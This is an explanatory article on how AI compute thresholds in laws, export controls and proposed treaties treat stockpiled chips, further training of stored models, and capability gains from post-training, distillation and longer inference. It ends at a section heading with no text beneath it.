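# How compute thresholds for AI treat stockpiled chips and quickly adaptable models

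## What compute thresholds measure

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used for AI, or compute, above which a rule imposes a duty, a licence requirement or a ban. For example, a developer may have to publish a safety plan once the compute used for a model passes a set amount, or a chip maker may need a licence to ship more than a set number of chips to one country. Regulators use compute as a stand-in for how capable and dangerous a model is. Compute is also hard to hide. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that frontier AI development needs thousands of them.

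Thresholds differ in what they count, which matters most for capacity that nobody is using yet. A country may have chips in storage, a company may be able to move chips from serving users to training a new model, and a laboratory may keep a model that a little more training would make much more capable. Whether a rule should count such capacity, and at what rate, depends largely on how fast the owner could bring it into use.

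### Training, inference and the units

A current AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Most of the computation has traditionally gone into one large first run. Post-training is any training after that run, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs). Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, as a chatbot does each time someone types a question. The same chips can be used for the first run, post-training and inference.

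The unit for a total is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. The unit for a rate is FLOP per second. The two relate as distance does to speed: a training run has a total, while a chip or a data centre has a rate. To turn a rate into a total one needs the number of chips, the time they run and their utilisation, which is the share of their peak speed that they reach in practice:

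total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Chips are usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia. Its peak speed is about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits). At 40% utilisation, one H100 delivers 989 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and 100,000 would reach 10^26 in the same time. The 40% is an assumption, and Scher and colleagues use 50% in their cost estimates, at a lower precision.

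An H100-equivalent is a unit of chip capacity equal to one H100, so a chip's value is its peak 16-bit speed divided by 989 trillion FLOP per second. US export controls use a different unit, Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

The formula includes a factor of two because a multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition. For the H100, it gives 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same figure and puts Nvidia's newer B200 at about 36,000 and the B300 at about 54,000. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. TPP and H100-equivalents can still compare chips differently, because TPP uses the highest value a chip reaches at any bit length, while H100-equivalents use only 16-bit performance.

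TPP began as a test for single chips. The US rules of October 2023 covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), and added a measure of performance density to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many smaller chips. Later rules sum TPP over whole data centres. Neither measure accounts for whether a chip is switched on.

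### Thresholds per model

The European Union's AI Act applies its compute threshold to individual models. The European Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. A provider may challenge the presumption by arguing that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement with fines. Models already on the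 market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

American states use a threshold ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to models above 10^26 operations. A year after it passed, Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treats the open questions as ones of implementation. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and, as WXXI News reported in October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

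These state laws may not last in their present form. A bill before the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, also uses a 10^26 threshold but would bar states from requiring risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsors differ, at least in emphasis, on how much of any stricter state law would survive. A Utah bill with the same threshold died in the state senate after the White House opposed it.

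All of these laws count the operations already used to train a model. Inference does not add to this total, however many people use the model, but further training can, under rules that differ between laws. None of the laws counts chips, so a developer that has stockpiled them but has no large model has no obligations under the threshold.

### Thresholds per cluster

A cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one task. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP per second for AI training (about 101,000 H100s) if its machines were in one data centre and connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order also required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including who held their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January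 2025.

Because the order used the theoretical maximum, a connected cluster counted in full even if it was idle or served chatbot users all day. Chips in crates did not count. The requirement for a fast network roughly separated capacity that could start training soon from capacity that could not, but it was all-or-nothing and did not mention time.

A draft agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets a far stricter cluster limit, though they concede that the political will for it does not exist. MIRI is a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks). Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.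 The ban would have covered several well-known open models, and Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

To make the training limits enforceable, the draft forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would track chips and check how they are used. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. A group just under the cluster limit therefore could not plausibly reach the banned range. The limit becomes less protective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year, and this is their main reason for also restricting research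 into AI algorithms.

The 16-chip limit applies to concentrations of chips whether or not they are running, so it covers a warehouse as well as a data centre. The draft is much looser on trained models, restricting new training but leaving existing models in use. Its rationale is that governments should stop training before it produces a dangerous system, because controls on inference would be more invasive.

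Scher and colleagues raise the timing problem as an objection to their own plan. If chips remain in monitored facilities, a country might have a short breakout time, which is the time it needs to reach a forbidden level once it decides to break the agreement. Decommissioning the chips and their supply chain might extend breakout time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues choose to keep the chips so that present AI can still be used, and they rely on verification and enforcement. Their limit on clusters does not vary with breakout time.

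### Thresholds per country, installation or customer

Export controls count chips as they cross a border. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how the AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the outgoing Biden administration in January 2025, divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies kept nearly free access, China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced an effective ban, and all other countries faced caps. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* puts the main cap for a middle-tier country at 50,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip), or 100,000 if its government reached an agreement with Washington. Companies that passed a strict security review were allowed up to 320,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s, or 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, needed no licence and did not count towards the national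 cap.

The Diffusion Rule never operated. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and its export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, formally rescinded it in November 2026 through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A few provisions survive, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the Diffusion Rule's separate export control on the weights of advanced closed models does not survive.

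Between the two, the US considered another draft rule. Reuters reported on it in March 2026, in a story The Indian Express ran as *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. Under the draft, even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. Buyers of up to 100,000 would need assurances between governments, installations of up to 200,000 could require visits by US officials, and anything larger might depend on investment in the United States. To escape the licence requirement, a small buyer would have had to run software that prevents its chips from joining a larger cluster. This condition addressed the chips' potential to be combined, which a chip count doesn't measure. The US withdrew the draft the same month, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

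The rule in force since 19 November 2026 instead counts the computing power that a data centre provides to certain companies. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s and applies across linked sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the trigger is the end customer. A data centre could hold a hundred times as many chips and stay below the threshold if the restricted companies rent few of them.

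Chips already in place can come under the rule later. If a foreign data centre starts to serve restricted companies above the threshold, it needs authorisation at that point, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule therefore covers capacity that is put to a new use without being moved, but it applies only once the use changes. It does not measure how much capacity could change use or how quickly.

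### What each rule counts

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Chip in a warehouse | Chip serving users | Stored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP per model | In force | No | No | Yes, at its training total, if offered on the EU market |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations per model | In force; from January 2027 | No | No | Yes, at its training total |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 FLOP per second per cluster | Revoked January 2025 | No | Yes, at peak speed, in a large enough cluster | Only under its separate 10^26 duty |
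| MIRI draft agreement | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities; 10^24 FLOP per training run | Proposal | Yes | Yes | No, unless someone trains it further |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 50,000 GPUs per middle-tier country, with exceptions | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 | Yes, once exported | Yes, once exported | Not in the cap; separate control on exporting weights |
| March 2026 export draft | Steps at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips | Withdrawn March 2026 | Yes, as part of a planned installation | Yes | No |
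| November 2026 export rule | 12 million aggregate TPP provided to restricted companies | In force | Only if it will serve restricted companies | Only if it serves restricted companies | No |

None of these rules weights computing capacity by how soon it could be used. They count each unit of compute in full or not at all, and they treat a chip that could start training tomorrow the same as one that needs months of construction work first. Similarly, where a law counts a stored model, it does so by the compute already spent on it, which indicates little about how capable the model would become after a short period of further training.

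Neither a limit on chips owned nor a limit on running chips measures readiness delay, the time between a country's decision to train a model and the moment its stored chips start work. Suppose countries A and B each own 100,000 H100s, and A runs all of them while B keeps half in storage. A limit on chips owned treats the two as equal, while a limit on running chips gives B half of A's total. Both then decide to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. If A can switch every chip to training at once, it needs about 29 days at 40% utilisation. B needs about 58 days with its running chips alone. If B can install the stored half in ten days, it finishes in about 34 days, five days after A. If installation takes three months, the stored chips arrive too late to help.

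## How rules count further training of an existing model

A developer can build a more capable model by further training one that it already has or that somebody else has published. Rules with a compute threshold therefore need a way to count the later training. Current and proposed rules use four methods: they add all of it to the original total, count it only if it exceeds a third of the original compute, count it only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute, or set a lower cap on it than on new training.

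A hypothetical case shows the differences most clearly. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold of 10^26, is trained further with another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This adds 13.3% to the original compute and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. The further training would take about 35 days on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

### Adding all later training to the total

California's SB 53 uses the simplest method. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law's threshold is cumulative, so operations from the first training run and from later fine-tuning or modifications all count toward it.

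This closes a gap that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes in Executive Order 14110. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its compute threshold. Suppose a developer has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a larger model from scratch would exceed the threshold and trigger the reporting duty. If the developer instead trains its existing model further on general data, and the law looks at each stage separately, neither stage may trigger the duty even though their combined compute exceeds the threshold.

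In the hypothetical case, the total exceeds California's threshold by 2%, so the law covers a developer that did both stages itself. Coverage is less clear if two companies were involved. The law applies to developers that have trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). That wording alone does not settle whether a company that modifies someone else's model has trained all of it. If the operations used to train the original model count toward the second company's total, its own 1.2 × 10^25 are enough to bring it under the law. If only its own operations count, it reaches 12% of the threshold. The first company stopped at 9 × 10^25, so the law would then cover neither company.

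### The EU's one-third criterion

In the EU, how further training counts depends on who does it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins when its large first training run starts. Any later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The provider therefore adds up all the compute used to train the model, much as in California, and must keep monitoring the total in case it later passes 10^25 FLOP.

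A downstream modifier is a company that changes a model without being its provider or acting for the provider. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than one third of the original's training compute. The European Commission reasons that a change of this size is likely to alter the model significantly, and that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the new risks. It chose a share rather than a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed amount would include minor changes to large models while leaving out major changes to small ones.

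A modifier that meets the criterion takes on duties for what it changed, such as documenting the modification and the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the additional safety duties. The Commission expects this to be rare for now, and its guidance for companies says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the AI Act.

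For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, one third is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier could therefore add nearly three times the compute at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and still take on no duties as a provider. The original provider would still have duties for the model it released. It can be unclear which of the two modified the model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the provider's online service. The Commission decides such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

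Many developers do not publish their training compute, so the guidelines set a fallback limit for modifiers that cannot be expected to know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it. The limit is one third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

The fallback reverses the outcome in the hypothetical case. If the modifier knows the original model's training compute, its own compute is 13.3% of that figure, far below the one-third limit. If it cannot know the figure, it has used 3.6 times the fallback limit and becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. The strict fallback gives modifiers a good reason to estimate the figure, but gives the original provider no obvious reason to disclose it.

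### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos think that a fully cumulative count covers too much. They cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Fine-tuning is also extremely common. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Some fine-tuning is meant to make models behave as people want, and a regulator would not want to discourage that.

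They therefore propose that fine-tuning should count towards the American threshold only if it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, in one run or several combined. They estimate that training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million, so 15% would cost about $15 million, which few individuals or research groups could spend. The proposal was written for Executive Order 14110, and since the order was revoked there has been no American rule to which it could apply as written.

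The 15% is a rounded version of 14.4%, which the paper's summary presents as the point where fine-tuning improves a model by a statistically significant amount. The number does not come from fine-tuning experiments. A footnote derives it from the Chinchilla scaling law, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, which relates the compute of a first training run to the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text). Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in loss at about 1%, which means that a drop of about 2% is needed for 95% confidence that a model has really improved. They take loss to fall with compute raised to the power of 0.15. The compute needed, relative to the original, is then:

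0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

This is weak support for a legal limit. The result depends heavily on two inputs, the exponent and the size of the random variation. An exponent of 0.10 would give 22%, and an exponent of 0.20 would give 11%. Halving the random variation would give about 7%. The scaling law also describes initial training on broad data, while fine-tuning usually concentrates on selected examples. A model could improve a great deal in one field while its average loss barely changes.

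Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions, including a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. They also call for better estimates, because the experiments behind the current ones were designed for other purposes. The 15% is probably best treated as an administrative cut-off that exempts small projects. It doesn't show that smaller amounts of training are safe.

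In the hypothetical case, the further training falls just short of the 15% cut-off, so the total stays at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP would bring it to 15%. Beyond that, all of the further training would count, for a total of about 1.035 × 10^26. Few developers could measure their compute precisely enough to know whether they had passed the cut-off. The EU guidelines accept estimates with an error margin of 30%. If the estimate for the original training were off by that much, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 19%.

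### Fixed amounts for existing models

Before it passed SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, fine-tuning would not have counted at all if the starting model was below 10^26. On that reading, the model in the hypothetical case would not have been covered, even if its further training had been several times larger.

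The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower limit and bans anything above it. New training may use up to 10^24 FLOP, but post-training may use only 10^23 FLOP. The lower cap is meant for models that predate the agreement. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them with openly published weights. Governments can't realistically stop people from using these models, but they may be able to stop anyone from modifying them on a large scale.

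The draft's definition of post-training is broader than this purpose requires. It covers any training run after a model's first one, along with all training of models that predate the agreement. A new model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore not receive a further run of 2 × 10^23, although the total would be well below 10^24. The cap also applies to each run separately, and the draft's articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. The approval requirement may partly make up for this, because any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors, and either side could refuse a series of runs that amounted to one large run.

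A fixed cap of 10^23 FLOP is proportionally tightest for the largest models. It is about 0.1% of the original compute for the hypothetical 9 × 10^25 FLOP model and 2.5% for DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24. The EU's criterion instead lets through a larger amount of further training for larger models. If the most capable models are also the ones that would become most dangerous with a little more training, the fixed cap is the safer choice. But it would also block a lot of harmless work, since even fine-tuning the hypothetical model with 1% of its original compute would use nine times the permitted amount.

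A post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP needs a limit on cluster size to go with it. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100-equivalents reach the cap in about three days, which leaves inspectors little time to notice. The 16 H100-equivalents that the draft allows outside monitored facilities would need about 183 days. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, which shortens the time to about 73 days, so a group could break the cap on a cluster that is legal to own. The cluster limit works better for the ban on new training above 10^24 FLOP, because reaching that threshold would take two years on the same assumptions.

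### The same case under each rule

| Rule or proposal | Original developer does the further training | Another company does it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Covered, with a total of 1.02 × 10^26 | Depends on whether the original's operations count as the second company's |
| EU guidelines | Still the same model, which already poses systemic risk | No provider duties at 13.3%; full duties if the original compute is unknown and cannot be estimated |
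| 15% proposal, with a 10^26 threshold | Not covered, as the total stays at 9 × 10^25 | Not covered |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered, as the original is below 10^26 | Not covered |
| MIRI draft agreement | Banned, at 120 times the post-training cap | Banned |

The rules differ partly because they serve different purposes. The EU criterion determines who must document a model and manage its risks, and if it misses a modification, the original provider still has duties. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent the training altogether, so missing a modification is a failure of the whole scheme. That is a reason for a much lower threshold, but not for 10^23 in particular, and Scher and colleagues call their thresholds best guesses that need further study.

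### Which compute belongs in the count

These results all assume agreement on what the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP figure includes. For models with systemic risk, the EU guidelines generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. When a developer merges existing models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce them counts too.

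The guidelines don't count compute for evaluations, failed experiments or auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. They also don't count compute for the teacher models used in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing model's outputs and can reach similar capabilities with much less compute of its own. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly updates the weights.

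*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting teacher models. The first of its seven principles is to count everything a project spends, including on versions the developer trained and then discarded. Its example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. According to Casper and colleagues, this figure left out the cost of the more powerful model that served as its teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends leaving out discarded versions. Casper and colleagues regard this as a loophole.

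Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two other ways to deal with distillation. A rule could cover every model whose teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. They propose similar adjustments for models that developers enlarge after training and for those that use unusually large amounts of inference.

Casper and colleagues exclude two things from their broad count. The first is work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can justify this to an auditor. The second is models and data that a developer obtains for free from others, because records for these are often poor and anyone can use them anyway. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then continuing to train it without counting the earlier work, a regulator could still count anything the same developer had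 released in the previous six months.

Under the remaining principles, developers could use reasonable estimates but should submit itemised reports that auditors can check. Cost and compute should have separate thresholds, because a developer can lower one by raising the other. For instance, paying people to write data is expensive but uses no compute, while generating data by machine is cheap but uses a lot of compute. Regulators should update the thresholds and accounting standards perhaps every three or six months.

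Counting more compute toward the original model can make a limit on further training easier to meet, if the limit is a share of the original's compute. Suppose the original model in the hypothetical case had learned from a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP. Counting the teacher would bring the original to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold before any further training. But it would also cut the further training's share from 13.3% to 6.3%. Counting more compute toward the further training has the opposite effect. If the developer spent another 2 × 10^24 FLOP on synthetic data for the further training, counting that but not the teacher would raise the share to 15.6%, above the 15% cut-off.

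The exception for free resources matters most for open models. If the 9 × 10^25 model were open and an unrelated company trained it further, only the company's own 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would count. Casper and colleagues recognise that modest further development can substantially change a highly capable model. They suggest that regulators may want to treat open models already above a threshold separately, as SB 1047 did, but they do not recommend a particular rule.

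### Training that has not happened yet

All four methods count training that a developer has done or has decided to do. The EU requires providers to estimate their compute before a large run, and their duty to notify the Commission can begin before the training ends. SB 53 applies as soon as a developer has initiated the training of a frontier model. The MIRI draft requires a report before any run above 10^22 FLOP. A developer without a plan to train has nothing to report, however quickly it could carry out the training once it decided to.

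Suppose two developers each store a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. One has 100,000 H100s, which it uses to serve chatbot users, and the other has 1,000. At 40% utilisation, the first would need about three days to add the 10^25 FLOP that would bring its model to the American threshold, and the second would need more than nine months. SB 53 and the EU rules treat the two models alike. The MIRI draft would place both sets of chips under monitoring, but it would apply the same cap on further training to both models.

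The first developer might not need to cross the threshold. If 1% more training on well-chosen data made the stored model much better in a restricted field, the developer could finish that training in a little over six hours, and total training compute would still be below 10^26.

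## How much capability further training can add quickly

Further training that adds 1% to a model's training compute may improve it as much in one field as using five or twenty times the original compute would, but hardly at all in another. Researchers express each gain as the amount of training compute that would have produced the same improvement, so that they can compare gains with each other and with a compute threshold.

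### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a model's original training compute would have to grow to match an improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the measure so that they could compare techniques that researchers had tested in different fields. One first measures the score of a model trained with compute C, then improves the model and measures again. The last step is to estimate the compute C′ that an unimproved model of the same family would need for the second score:

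compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP scores 50% on a chemistry test, and further training with 9 × 10^22 FLOP raises this to 60%. If models of the same family would need 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP to reach 60% without the further training, then it improves the score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. A rule that adds up FLOP would record an increase of 0.1%. On 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the further training takes a little over six hours, while training the larger model would take about 3.6 years.

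Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to published results for more than a dozen techniques. Most had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Besides post-training, the techniques include better prompts and software that lets a model use tools or check its own work. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
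| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on factual, arithmetic and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths word problems | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on general science tests, over 67 on hard maths | About 10% | Unchanged |
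| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as much |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and most of their estimates are lower bounds from comparing two models. The figure of 26, for example, comes from a model with 6 billion weights that beat one with 175 billion once a second model picked its answers. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much compute. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their technique looks best.

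A very high gain can mean that extra original training does little to improve the test score. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for hard maths, they got a gain of 1.2 million for cleaned data combined with majority voting (taking the model's most common answer), and they regard some of these estimates as implausible. A regulator also cannot multiply the gains of several techniques, because Davidson and colleagues suspect that each one adds less when others are already in place. The measure can show whether an improvement is worth a factor of 2 or 20, but it is too imprecise to decide whether a model is just above or below a legal limit.

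### Reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 was the first of these reasoning models. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in August 2025, estimates the gain from this training by plotting the scores of OpenAI's models against their training compute. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1. Other tests and pairs of models gave multiples between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

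The added training compute was probably less than 20% of the original. For the model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 20% would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 53 days on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, or about five days on 100,000. Because 20% is well below the EU's one-third criterion, a company could add reasoning training to someone else's model, achieve a tenfold gain on some tests and still not become the model's provider.

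Only part of the gain came from the training itself, because reasoning models also write much longer answers. Epoch AI compared a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet that answers directly with three versions that reason at length first. It estimated that training and longer answers contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3 from each. The estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Gains also varied by subject. About a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or working out where a photo was taken.

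These figures describe the first reasoning models. Developers have since moved more of their compute into later training, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to what they use now. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

To find out whether the gain from reinforcement learning is predictable, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models to play chess. Their models had between 5 million and 1 billion weights. Each learned from records of human games, then from worked examples, and finally through reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single correct solution. Within the range they tested, scores followed a simple formula:

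score = reference score + B × log10(compute / reference compute)

Compute here means the amount used for reinforcement learning, and B is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds to the score. For example, if B were 8 and a model scored 40% at the reference compute, using a hundred times that compute would raise its score to 56%.

A model's loss after its first training run predicted its score at a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more data in that run started with higher scores and also improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion weights trained on mathematics. This gives some support to counting a stored model by its original training compute, at least when comparing models from one family within one field.

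The result may not hold for the models that thresholds cover. The largest first run in the chess experiments used 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1.5 million times less than the American threshold. The formula also describes only the early part of the curve. Scores must level off eventually, but Shen and colleagues could not find the maximum without much longer runs.

The tests also show that a higher score can reflect greater reliability more than new ability. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles models solved at the first attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the share solved at least once in sixteen attempts. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led models to choose correct moves they had almost never chosen before, though it also reinforced some wrong ones. If someone can easily check many attempts, further training may add less danger than the rise in first-attempt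 scores suggests.

### Distillation, expansion and longer inference

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute a developer can save through three other routes to a more capable model. The developer can use an existing model as a teacher, add untrained weights to an existing model and train the larger model, or use more inference compute for each answer.

One estimate is that reusing a model cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of about 10. The evidence is mixed, because some of the studies cited for it measured compute and others measured the size of the finished model. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but this does not mean that training it took 7.5 times less compute than an equally capable model would have needed. In a direct comparison from the same source, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor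 of 2.5.

One of their main examples is Orca, a small model that learned from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT. They take its factor of 10 from Davidson and colleagues, who did not know how much compute OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, so estimated a range of 4 to 24 times Orca's compute and chose a value near the middle. Two other studies support a factor of about 10, but they concern agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one, reuse saved a factor of 10 to 15 when the new agent only had to match the old one, and a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to surpass it.

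Distillation works best for catching up because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, learning from a better teacher cannot improve the best existing model. A country with a weaker stored model could gain a lot quickly if it had access to a strong one. A laboratory with the strongest model would need another method.

Pistillo and Villalobos report that expansion saves 20% to 76% of training compute, equivalent to factors of 1.25 to about 4.2. The 76% figure comes from an image model. Savings for the language models, which were mostly about the size of BERT and GPT-2 (from 2018 and 2019), ranged from about 22% to 60%. Even a 76% saving would not make expansion quick. A run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 293 days on 10,000 H100s would still take 70 days.

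Using more compute at inference can improve a model without further training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Most abilities stop improving beyond that, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. These figures come mainly from a 2023 study for Epoch AI that Villalobos co-wrote, and from experiments in which a model tried the same problem many times. Davidson and colleagues found a result consistent with the general estimate for AlphaCode, a model that writes computer programs. Sampling 1,000 times as many solutions improved it as much as a more than hundredfold increase in training compute would.

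In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives a similar example, in which a capability that would normally require 10^26 FLOP of training might require only 10^24 if the model used much more inference. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that this tradeoff between training and inference can vary by task.

Longer inference uses more compute for every answer. A party with 10,000 chips that runs 1,000 times the usual inference per request can handle only a thousandth as many requests. How much a stored model can do on short notice therefore depends partly on how many chips its owner can use, even if nobody trains the model again, and a cap on post-training does not limit what the owner can gain from longer inference.

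### What an open model could become

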